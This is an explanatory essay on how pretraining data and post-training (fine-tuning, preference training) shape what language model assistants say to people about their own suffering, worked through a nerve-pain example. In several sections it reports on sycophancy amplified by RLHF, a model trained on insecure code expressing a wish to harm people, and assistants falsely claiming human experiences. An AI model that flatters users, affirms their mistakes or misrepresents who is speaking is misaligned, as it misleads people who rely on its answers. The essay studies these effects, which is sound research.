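# How post-training changes what language models say about suffering

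## Pretraining, post-training and what a model can know about suffering

Large language models are computer programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Developers build these models in two broad stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which includes many first-person accounts of illness, grief, pain and despair. Post-training is all the later training that turns the pretrained model into an assistant, including the training meant to make it safe.

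People ask AI assistants about their own suffering, and the answers depend on both pretraining and post-training. Post-training may make a model withhold or distort true and useful information, or rightly withhold information that would do harm. Few studies compare what a model says about suffering before and after post-training, so the evidence on which of these happens is mostly indirect. It comes from research on related subjects, such as how models store facts, when they refuse and how they express sympathy.

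### How a base model comes to write in many voices

The base model is the model after pretraining and before post-training. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes its training data as essentially the whole web, or a massive portion of it. Most of the text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages, and developers add digitised books, code, academic papers and Wikipedia. Common Crawl pages make up 85.3% of Dolma, an openly published corpus of three trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

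*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how much pretraining text is people writing about their own lives. The study used small classifiers to sort every page in 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text by topic and by format. Personal blogs, which typically relate the writer's experiences and opinions, made up 22.9% of the corpus, and comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3%. By topic, health pages, including those on mental health, made up 6.5%. The study did not count testimony, meaning what people say or write about their own experience, or testimony about suffering in particular. But topic and format were nearly independent for most pairs, so multiplying the shares suggests that health blogs and health discussions make up roughly 2% of the corpus, or about four billion tokens. That estimate will include some diet tips and posts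 about sick dogs, and it probably misses much writing about bereavement or loneliness that falls under other topics.

Developers also filter the corpus, and their choice of filter affects whose writing remains. FineWeb-Edu, which scores pages for educational value, more than doubled the share of health pages, to 14.3%, and raised encyclopedia-style articles from 3.6% to 15.2%. It cut personal blogs to 16.2% and comment sections to 4.4%. A model pretrained on that selection is probably trained on more text about illness, with a smaller proportion of it written by people who are ill. DCLM-fasttext, which favours text resembling a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations, instead raised blogs to 26.0% and comments to 12.4%. Filtering before post-training may therefore explain some of what an assistant fails to say about suffering.

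Predicting all this text requires more than memorizing phrases. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, compare a base model to an author who has to work out the characters' psychology. To continue a forum thread well, the model must simulate the people posting in it, with their goals, temperaments and writing styles. The researchers call these simulated characters personas.

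If someone writes "I have had nerve pain for six years. Does it get better?", a base model continues the text as a document rather than answering in the ordinary sense. If the preceding text looks like a patients' forum, the likely continuation is a post by another member, which might be kind or might advertise a supplement. If the question appears on a clinic's page of common questions, the model will more likely produce a paragraph in a doctor's voice. With no preceding text, it may continue in the writer's own voice, describing their pills or a lost job. Each continuation is a guess at what such a document would contain, and the training objective does not favour true or helpful continuations over typical ones.

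Base models have become less raw than this account suggests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI released in full. After pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the team trained the models on another 100 billion tokens that included instructions and worked reasoning, to prepare them for post-training. They still call the result a base model. Researchers who use such a model to study what models learn from ordinary human writing can expect it to behave somewhat like an assistant already.

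### How post-training makes one assistant of it

A developer can get a rudimentary assistant out of a base model without changing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Marks and colleagues describe an early method that places fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's message, so that the model continues in the same manner. Post-training changes the weights themselves. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, uses this difference to distinguish instruction tuning from putting examples in a prompt.

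Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good replies. Preference training comes next. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several replies to the same message and people rank them. A separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and developers then train the language model to write replies that score well. Direct preference optimization is a simpler method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies and needs no reward model. Both methods reweight what the model would have written anyway, making some replies more likely and others less likely.

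Much therefore depends on the comparisons. *Large Language Models* lists unrepresentative raters and almost entirely English data among the limits of the early work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a choice between two replies may hide how strongly the rater felt. The data would look the same whether a rater found one answer to the nerve-pain question slightly warmer or found the other answer cruel. The process rarely ends after one pass, and developers of commercial systems keep revising the preference data, the test questions and the safety policies.

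Olmo 3's developers published everything, so readers can see what went into training it as an assistant. For the version meant for ordinary conversation, Ettinger and colleagues used 2,152,112 prompts in supervised fine-tuning. About half were mathematics, code, logic puzzles and similar problems with checkable answers, and about 5% were safety prompts. Preference training used 259,922 prompts, about 10% of which concerned safety. In many of the preference pairs, no person chose the preferred reply. Either it came from a large model and the rejected reply from a much smaller one, or a GPT model judged the replies. A last stage of reinforcement learning covered general chat, mathematics and code. None of the published categories is dedicated to illness, grief or emotional support, though the 302,406 general chat prompts may well include such conversations.

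This recipe spreads safety examples and comparisons across the training stages instead of giving them a stage of their own. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo assistant scored 92.1 on the developers' safety tests after supervised fine-tuning, 88.9 after preference training and 89.5 at the end, which suggests that the model learned most of its safe behavior by imitating worked examples, before preference training began. Commercial developers may weight these stages differently. In a December 2025 post on protecting users' well-being, Anthropic described rewarding its Claude models for appropriate replies about suicide and self-harm. It defined "appropriate" using feedback from real people and data generated from its own ideas about Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts.

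The way an assistant responds to a person in pain may also come from training examples on unrelated subjects. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training selects and refines one persona, which they call the Assistant, from the many that the base model can simulate. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. They use this to explain why a model trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people. Someone who slips flaws into code is more likely to be malicious. By the same logic, thousands of examples of careful refusal could teach a model that the Assistant is cautious and official, and the model would then answer the question about nerve pain in that character. This last step is a conjecture, and the studies cited for the general effect did not test it on suffering. Anthropic also expressed doubt, in its summary of the idea, about how complete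 the account is and whether it will still hold as post-training grows longer and more intensive.

Comparisons of base and tuned models on other subjects give mixed evidence on how much post-training changes a model. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that base models predict people's responses in psychology experiments better than their tuned versions. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that post-training barely changes where a model stores simple facts.

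### Controls outside the weights

An assistant product includes more than a language model. The company that runs it usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. The company may also run classifiers, small separate models that scan the conversation for signs of risk. The interface can also show material the language model did not write.

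Anthropic's post describes all three for conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude's system prompt includes guidance on sensitive conversations. When a classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction centred on suicide, a banner appears with helplines and other sources of human support. The listings come from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of such services in more than 170 countries. A user could easily mistake the banner for part of Claude's answer, but retraining the model would not remove it.

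The boundary is less clear in practice, because an outside control can also change the wording of a reply. In an August 2025 post on its safeguards, Anthropic said that when a classifier detects likely misuse, such as spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the system prompt during the conversation. The same mechanism could make a model's replies to a distressed user more guarded halfway through a conversation, without changing the model's weights.

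A researcher who tests a public chatbot measures the whole product, while one who runs a downloaded model with no system prompt comes much closer to measuring post-training alone. Anthropic ran its evaluations on suicide and self-harm without the system prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. When a study reports that "the chatbot gave a hotline number", readers can infer little about post-training unless they know which set-up was used.

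### What testimony can give a model, and what it cannot

Experiential knowledge is what people learn by living through something. A language model can hold only what they have reported of it.

Written testimony can still convey a lot about suffering. A person who has had nerve pain for six years can record which drug made it impossible to drive, or how long they waited for a specialist. They can describe how the illness went, including the flares, the good month that raised their hopes, and the point at which they stopped looking for a cure. They can pass on ways of coping, from choosing clothes that don't touch the sore place to rationing effort over a week. They can also offer words for the sensation, such as "burning" and "electric", which may help someone new to the pain describe it better at their next appointment. And they can explain what they wish other people knew, for instance that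 looking well is not the same as being well, or that it's hard to respond politely when people keep suggesting yoga.

A pretrained model has been trained on many accounts of suffering, while a sufferer may know only their own case and a few others. This breadth could help someone who wants to know the range of outcomes, but it is no substitute for a prognosis. People who recover may stop posting, and Barolo notes that patterns over-represented in the training text become over-represented in the output. If most forum posts about long-term nerve pain come from people who still have it, a model that continues such posts will make recovery look rarer than it is.

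Testimony cannot supply the experience of having felt the pain, and philosophers disagree about what exactly is missing without it. In Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment, Mary, a scientist confined to a black-and-white room, knows every physical fact about colour vision and still seems to learn something when she first sees red. David Lewis replied that Mary gains no new fact, only the abilities to recognise, remember and imagine the colour. On either view, reading alone could not have given her what she gains by seeing red. A language model has not had six years of nerve pain, so it cannot honestly offer the company of someone who has. But words can convey most of what the asker could act on, including the likely course, the things worth trying and the fact that others have felt the same.

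### One question, three replies

Here are three replies that the nerve-pain question might receive, all invented for illustration.

A base model given a forum thread to continue could easily write a reply in the voice of a fellow patient: "Nine years for me. It never left, but around year four I stopped organising my life around the day it would, and that did more for me than the last two drugs. Mornings are still bad."

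A blunt statement might be: "It may not. After six years you should plan for some of the pain to stay."

A reply that offers validation (telling people that their feelings are understandable or legitimate) and then advice might read: "I'm so sorry you're going through this. Six years is a long time, and it makes sense that you feel worn down. With the right support, many people find relief. Have you considered talking to a pain specialist?"

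The peer-style account is false when it comes from an assistant, because the assistant didn't live through the nine years of pain. Tuned models do sometimes make such claims. Marks and colleagues report that Claude, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and that a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. But the problem is the first-person framing, and an assistant could present the same content as something that people with long-standing pain have written.

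The most accurate reply depends on the cause of the pain and what the user has already tried, and one line of text includes neither. To compare the replies, suppose that after six years, a minority of people with this user's condition improve markedly, most still have some pain, and many of those who still have pain find that living with it becomes easier.

### Suppression, distortion and filtering

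Comparing the assistant's reply with the base model's output shows only that something changed. Whether the change was for the worse depends on what would have helped the person who asked, so each of the three terms below combines the reply, the base model's output and that person's needs.

| Term | What the base model can produce | What the assistant says | What would serve the asker |
|---|---|---|---|
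| Suppression | Content that is true and bears on the question | A reply without it | Having that content |
| Distortion | Content on the same matter, accurate or not | A version that leaves the person with a false belief | A correct belief |
| Filtering | Content that is false, dangerous or unsuited to this person | A reply that omits or reworks it | Not receiving it as it stands |

The validating reply can filter, suppress and distort at once. Some of the forum voices available to the base model would tell the user to double a dose or stop a prescription overnight. The reply leaves out such advice, which is filtering and helps the user. It also leaves out the two things the user most plainly asked about, that most people in this position keep some pain and that many find it easier to live with. If the user wanted to know these things, leaving them out is suppression. Finally, the reply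 distorts without stating anything false. "Many people find relief" is true if relief can mean a slightly better night, but as an answer to "does it get better?" it suggests that the pain will probably go away, which is false on the supposed facts.

The other two replies can also mislead. The blunt one gives the prognosis for the pain but leaves out what many people with such pain report about the rest of their lives, so a frightened reader may take it to mean that nothing will improve. The peer-style account includes both but misleads the user about who is speaking.

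These labels describe replies, and showing that post-training caused them requires further evidence. If the base model cannot produce the missing content, perhaps because a quality filter removed most patients' forums from the corpus, then the model never learned it and post-training did not suppress it. If the content returns when the system prompt is removed, the cause was the prompt rather than the weights. A distortion can also come from pretraining. An assistant that makes recovery sound rarer than it is may only be repeating the slant of the patients' forums in its training data.

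The last column of the table is the hardest to fill in, because it differs between people who type the same words. One person with six years of nerve pain may be deciding whether to pay for another round of treatment, and needs to know how likely it is to work. Another may be asking whether there is any point in going on. The blunt reply could help the first person and endanger the second, and the assistant cannot tell from a single line which of them it is talking to unless it asks.

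## How preference training makes some replies rare

In theory, preference training changes how often a model gives a reply but never eliminates it entirely. A moderate difference in what raters like can make one reply almost universal and another so rare that few users ever see it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates how much these frequencies change in an idealised version of preference training by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The paper studies sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is wrong, but the mathematics holds for any trait of a reply, including comfort and candour.

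### From raters' choices to a reward

The reward model gives each reply y to a message x a score r(x,y), called the reward. Developers usually fit these scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between the rewards of two replies, y and y′, determines how often raters prefer one to the other:

P(raters prefer y to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two replies have the same reward, raters split evenly between them. If the rewards differ by 1, raters choose the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change these percentages, because they depend only on the difference.

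When developers train the language model on this reward, they add a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model answers x with y, and π_base(y|x) for the same probability in the starting model. For each message, the training maximises

Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − (1/β) Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model has not changed and grows as the model shifts towards replies it used to give rarely. The number β measures training pressure, and a larger β means a weaker penalty on this divergence. Some papers, such as *EXACT* (2026), use β for the weight of the penalty, so in those papers a larger β means that training changes the model less.

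Suppose that training could set the probability of every reply separately, as long as they add up to one. At the best setting, moving a little probability from one reply to another brings no gain, which requires

r(x,y) − (1/β) log[π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)] = the same constant for every reply

Solving for π gives the reweighting formula:

π_β(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β r(x,y)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a short proof that π_β is the only maximum. Any other π falls short by its KL divergence from π_β, divided by β.

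The formula implies that if one reply scores Δ more than another, training multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by exp(βΔ).

The starting model in the formula is whatever model preference training begins with. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this model has usually already had supervised fine-tuning. The example below skips that stage and starts from the base model.

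### The nerve-pain question with numbers

In this example, the three replies to "I have had nerve pain for six years. Does it get better?" are the only ones the model can give. The base shares and rewards are invented for illustration.

| Reply | Base share | Reward | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer account | 50% | 0 | 18% | 3% |
| Blunt statement | 20% | −1 | 3% | 0.2% |
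| Validation with advice | 30% | 2 | 79% | 97% |

At β = 1, the numerators are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the peer account, 0.2 × 0.37 = 0.07 for the blunt statement and 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22 for the validating reply. Dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives the shares.

These rewards imply that raters choose the validating reply over the peer account 88% of the time. They choose the peer account the other 12% of the time, but at β = 2 only 3% of users receive it. Both the peer account and the blunt statement tell the user that the pain may not go away, and together they fall from 70% of replies to 21% and then 3%. Training has therefore suppressed this information for users who needed it, even though no rater voted against telling them.

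Weak preferences can have the same effect as strong ones if the training pressure, β, is high. If raters favour one reply over another by only 55% to 45%, the reward gap is 0.2. At β = 10, that gap multiplies the odds of the favoured reply over the other by about 7.4, as much as a gap of 2 does at β = 1.

### When a trait becomes more common

A user cares less about exact wording than about traits, such as whether the reply mentions that pain often lasts. Let g(x,y) measure how strongly a reply shows some trait. The covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues gives the change in its average:

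E_β[g] − E_base[g] = Cov_base(g, e^(βr)) / Z

E is the average over a model's replies, and Cov_base is the covariance among the starting model's replies. A trait becomes more common exactly when it goes with high reward (strictly, with high e^(βr)) among the starting model's replies. This follows from the reweighting formula, which gives the trained model's average of g as the starting model's average of g·e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting model's average of g leaves the covariance.

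In the example, g is 1 for the validating reply and 0 for the others. At β = 1 the covariance is 2.22 − 0.3 × 2.79 = 1.38. Dividing by 2.79 gives an increase of 0.49, so the probability of the validating reply rises from 30% to 79%, as in the table.

When the pressure β is low, the change in how common a trait is roughly equals β times the covariance between the trait and the reward, so comparing average rewards with and without the trait shows the direction of change. High pressure gives more weight to exceptionally high scores and can reverse that direction. For example, suppose validating replies always score 1, while nine in ten candid replies score 0 and the tenth, unusually well put, scores 5. Candid replies average only 0.5, so training at low pressure makes them rarer. At β = 1, the high-scoring tenth gets enough weight to make candid replies more common overall. Whether candour grows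 may therefore depend on whether the starting model ever writes a candid reply that raters score very highly.

The theorem requires only that the trait accompany high reward, whether or not raters care about it. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived the same relation for single training steps, as a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, and checked it in real training runs. They trained a small model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, five of nine runs produced a model that also followed almost every wrong suggestion. No run did so when the suggestions were right a quarter of the time or less. The equation's predictions came within 0.016 of the measured change. Candour about a prognosis could decline in the same way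 even if raters had nothing against it, for instance because the candid replies they saw also tended to be curt.

### Whether real rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and guesses that it can. For each question, they told a model to write 64 replies supporting the user's view and 64 correcting it. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the replies.

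The reward models scored the correction higher on most questions, but on roughly 30–40% the agreeing replies scored higher on average. This share was slightly larger when the user had challenged a previous answer with "Are you sure?", and similar for reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Researchers drew several replies from a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more replies made the chosen one more likely to endorse a mistake on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the rest. The model also endorsed mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

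These experiments are good evidence for the mechanism but weak evidence about suffering, because all the questions had checkable answers and none of the experiments measured comfort. The instructions to agree may also have made the replies more encouraging, and the team did not control for sentiment or length. If the reward models were partly scoring tone, the results overstate the reward for agreement, but they would then hint at a reward for sounding supportive, which is more relevant to replies about suffering.

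Shapira and colleagues also derived a penalty that would stop a trait from becoming more common if it were subtracted from the reward for every reply that shows the trait. In the nerve-pain example at β = 1, a penalty of 2.2 on the validating reply would hold it at 30%. The peer account would then rise to 61% and the blunt statement would fall to 9%, because raters still prefer the peer account to the blunt statement. Shapira and colleagues proved that this penalty is the smallest change to the reward that would work, but did not test it in training.

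### What raters reward, and who they are

The reward gap comes only from comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues proved that, if the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the average gap equals the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply in those comparisons. The reward can therefore favour correction even when raters choose agreement more often. For example, if raters chose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, agreement would win 54% of comparisons, but the average reward would be slightly higher for correction.

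Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when people rate replies to their own messages. That would complicate the obvious remedy of having people in pain rate the answers to their own questions. They know best what they wanted to hear, but it may not be what would help them.

In preference data on personal advice, the preferred replies tend to be more comforting. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 such requests from three datasets and finds significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language in the preferred ones. The preferred replies were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

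The general preference for agreement is weaker than the invented rewards above suggest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how much replies in three preference datasets endorsed the user's claims. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 percentage points, with ties in the rest. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Leaving out ties, HH-RLHF raters chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of roughly 0.35.

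Much of this preference for agreeable replies was appropriate, since it was often largest where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's raters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such differences partly to who rates the replies and in what role. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open platform, Community Alignment recruits people in five countries to capture diverse values, and HH-RLHF used crowdworkers, who were instructed to choose as if they had written the requests themselves. None of the three selects raters for having lived through what the user describes. A crowdworker imagining six years of nerve pain can judge whether a reply sounds kind, but has little basis for judging whether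 it is what someone who has had that pain for years needs.

Often the rater is another model, as in many of Olmo 3's preference pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, that were especially likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic replies. They then trained a small model using judges instructed to either emphasise or suppress each value. Emphasising a value raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with suppressing it. The effect is small, and they chose the values because they were likely to produce it, but it shows that developers can make a model more sycophantic through well-meant instructions, even if no human rater prefers sycophantic replies.

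Raters also tend to prefer familiar replies. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they favour replies with high probability under the base model, even among equally correct ones. In the reweighting formula, this bias makes common replies even more common. If the reward includes α·log π_base(y|x), each reply's share after training is proportional to π_base raised to the power 1 + αβ. With αβ = 1, odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1. Testimony contains many unusual details, so any one account is less probable than a stock expression of sympathy. The bias towards familiar replies could therefore make testimony rarer even if raters had no particular preference for comforting replies.

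Replies can get better on average while becoming less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that, in creative writing, the effective number of distinct stories a model wrote for one prompt fell from 6.9 to 2.6 after post-training, but the tuned models' stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. A rater who sees only two replies at a time can't notice that the model gives everyone nearly the same reply.

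### How much happens before preference training

The strongest evidence against blaming preference training comes from open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) gave three families of these models 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, and an AI judge marked whether each reply validated the user's feelings. The table shows the percentage of replies that did.

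| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 22.0 | 80.0 | 75.5 | 74.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 26.4 | 83.9 | 89.5 | 88.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 29.9 | 64.9 | 61.2 | 60.7 |

Replies written by people scored 19.3%. Many of the base models' replies were garbled, and counting only the coherent ones raises the base models' scores to between 37% and 47%. Even so, nearly all the increase in validation comes before preference training, which slightly raises it in Olmo 3 and slightly lowers it in the other two. On three sycophancy benchmarks, preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

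In these results, supervised fine-tuning turns a varied base model into a validating assistant before preference training begins. This weakens the simple explanation that the change comes from raters' liking for comfort, acting through preference training. Supervised fine-tuning also narrows the replies more severely. It trains the model to imitate one example answer per message and, in its basic form, has no penalty for moving away from the base model. In the ideal case, the model therefore gives that answer all the probability and every other reply none.

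Raters' preferences may still have influenced the three models indirectly, because larger models that had been through preference training wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence. The three models are also small, and larger commercial assistants may differ.

### Bringing a rare reply back

The reweighting formula multiplies the probability of each reply by a positive number. Preference training can therefore make a reply rare, but it can't eliminate one the starting model could give or add one it could never give. Because π_base(y|x) depends on the message x, a different prompt can make a rare reply more likely.

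Suppose the nerve-pain question appears in what looks like a patients' forum, which raises the peer account's base share to 98% and leaves 1% for each of the other two replies. With the same rewards and β = 2, the model gives the peer account 64% of the time, up from 3%. A direct request for what other patients have written might raise that share further, since raters would presumably reward a reply that did what the user asked.

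Real training can change replies more or less than the formula implies. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes runs where the change was smaller. These runs raised the reward for certain formatting habits under penalties equivalent to β between 100 and 400. At β = 100, the formula implies that a reward gap of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of 22,000. The measured response levelled off well below the formula's ideal, and halving the penalty increased it by less than 40%, whereas the formula implies it would double.

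Training can also suppress a reply more than the formula predicts. The derivation assumes that every reply to every message can be adjusted separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one prompt also changes the replies to others, including prompts that ask for the disfavoured reply.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) looked for this effect in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* by training models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, and then telling them to answer from the other side. The models could do so at first, but as training went on they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the instruction, even on topics absent from training. Supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning all caused this shift. The ability to answer from the other side lasted longer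 when the models answered in their own words than when they picked from two options, but it declined in both cases.

The training in these experiments was deliberately one-sided, unlike the mixture used to train commercial assistants. Asking ordinary tuned models for variety helps, but *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that it does not restore the base model's full range.

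The models that stopped following instructions had mostly also stopped recognising which answer expressed the opposing view. Dierking and colleagues gave the most affected models a short round of extra training on recognition alone. The models' success rate at answering from either side on request then rose from near zero to over 90%, and they largely kept their trained default. For these models, at least, a failed prompt was poor evidence that the ability could not be recovered.

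## Whether the knowledge is removed, altered or only unspoken

When a tuned assistant leaves out something that patients often report, post-training may have removed what the base model learned, altered it, or left it intact but unspoken. If the knowledge was removed, the weights can no longer produce it. If it was altered, the model now holds a different version. If it is only unspoken, it is latent, meaning that researchers can show the model learned it and can still use it, but it rarely appears in the model's default answers.

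The difference matters to someone who has had nerve pain for six years and asks a model about it. If the model has the knowledge but doesn't express it, a better question may be enough to get it. If post-training altered the knowledge, the model will answer a direct question fluently but wrongly, and the user will have no reason to ask again. If post-training removed it, no question will help, and the developer would have to train the model on patients' accounts again.

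### What each hypothesis predicts

| Hypothesis | When a user asks directly for what patients report | Inside the model | Training needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Generic or invented content, however the user asks | No trace of what the base model held | About as much as for a model that never saw such accounts |
| Altered | A different answer, given consistently | Signals that agree with the new answer | Enough to displace the new version |
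| Unspoken | The missing content | Signals much like the base model's | Little or none |

Different hypotheses may be true of different material. A model could retain information about a drug's side effects while its representation of daily life on that drug becomes more cheerful. The reweighting formula supports the hypothesis that the knowledge is only unspoken, since it never reduces a reply's probability to zero, but real training changes weights that all replies share.

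It is much easier to show that a model has kept knowledge than that it has lost it. Researchers only need to draw out the missing content once to show that the model still has it, as when a model gives clinicians fuller answers than it gives patients. If they fail, they may only have asked badly. For example, Dierking and colleagues' models seemed to have lost one side of a cultural disagreement until a little extra training brought it back.

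### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that post-training leaves a model's knowledge unchanged goes back to *LIMA* (2023). It proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that alignment (roughly, post-training) teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to make an assistant. To test this, the researchers collected only 1,000 prompts and responses, some from question-and-answer forums and some that they wrote themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. A model trained on these examples followed instructions well.

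*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objected that such experiments mainly tested chatbot-style conversation, where a model needs little more than a change of style. They showed much less about reasoning, or about whether a model can gain new knowledge after pretraining. The hypothesis also left "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, so its supporters and critics could cite different results without contradicting each other.

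Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offered a definition. They measure the complexity of a task by the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. Write C(T) for that length when the program has to work alone, and C(T|θ) when it can also use a model with weights θ. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

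I(T;θ) = C(T) − C(T|θ)

The program can be anything that adapts the model to the task, such as a prompt, some training examples or a small set of changes to the weights. In tests on mathematics, translation and instruction following, some models performed strongly with programs as short as 151 kilobytes. Base models often needed megabytes or gigabytes to perform strongly, but far shorter programs were enough after post-training.

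So for these tasks, post-training made existing abilities much easier to reach. But developers train directly for mathematics and instruction following, so the same may not hold for testimony. The measure would still separate the three hypotheses if T were the task of telling people with an illness what others with it have reported. If the knowledge had been removed, C(T|θ) would rise to its level in a model that had never seen such accounts. If it had been altered, the program would have to contain the corrections. If it were only unspoken, a suitable prompt would be enough. That prompt might be shorter than the one the base model needs, because a tuned assistant can follow a one-line request, while a base model may need a prompt written to look like a forum thread.

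No procedure can compute C(T|θ) exactly. Any program that works sets an upper limit on it, so experiments of this kind can show that a model still has some knowledge but cannot prove that the knowledge is gone.

### How much of post-training is on the surface

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to isolate the superficial part of post-training. A language model passes text through many layers, and the final layer gives every possible next token a score. The team took base versions of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, froze everything except this final layer, and trained an addition to it to imitate the next-token probabilities of the matching chat model. The resulting hybrid combined the base model's processing with as much of the chat model's manner as one simple layer could learn.

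These are the results for the model with 7 billion parameters. A lower harm score means safer replies to dangerous requests.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Maths problems solved | Truthful and informative answers | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 3.84 |
| Base model tuned by the LIMA method | 5.8% | 42% | 4.63 |
| Base model with new final layer | 14.0% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Chat model | 23.0% | 68% | 1.00 |

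Across the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the new final layer reproduced all of the chat models' gains in safety, 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in mathematics. The hybrid's mistakes in mathematics were often in the content rather than the presentation. In one problem about the price of pastries, it set out its working as neatly as the chat model did but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

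The result shows that a model can acquire an assistant's caution without losing any knowledge, since the hybrid keeps the base model's deeper layers. The remaining gaps in mathematics and truthfulness suggest that Meta's actual training did change those layers to some extent. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and developers have since made post-training much longer.

Chen and colleagues also found that the base and chat models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of a reply, and that the new final layer captured nearly all of this early difference. In the validating reply to the nerve-pain question, those tokens are roughly "I'm so sorry you're going through this." Because each later word depends on the earlier ones, a superficial change to the opening could steer the rest of the reply away from content the model still holds. The study did not test this on emotional conversations.

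### Where models store simple facts

Du and colleagues looked inside the models using a technique called patching. They first run the model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and save its internal activity at every layer and token for each. Then they run the false statement again, but replace the activity at one layer and one token with what they saved from the true statement. If the model's answer shifts from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that location carries some of the knowledge that decides the answer.

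The team repeated the swap at each location and averaged the results over as many as several hundred pairs of statements to map where the knowledge matters. They did this for Llama-3.1-8B and for Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, before and after post-training. The maps for each base model and its final assistant correlated at 0.981 to 0.998 for Llama and 0.984 to 0.999 for Mistral.

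A version of Mistral with only supervised fine-tuning showed no correlation with its base model on negated translations. However, it did so badly on that task, tending to call false statements true, that patching could reveal nothing. The high correlations mainly show that the most important locations coincide, because the researchers set weak effects to zero before comparing the maps.

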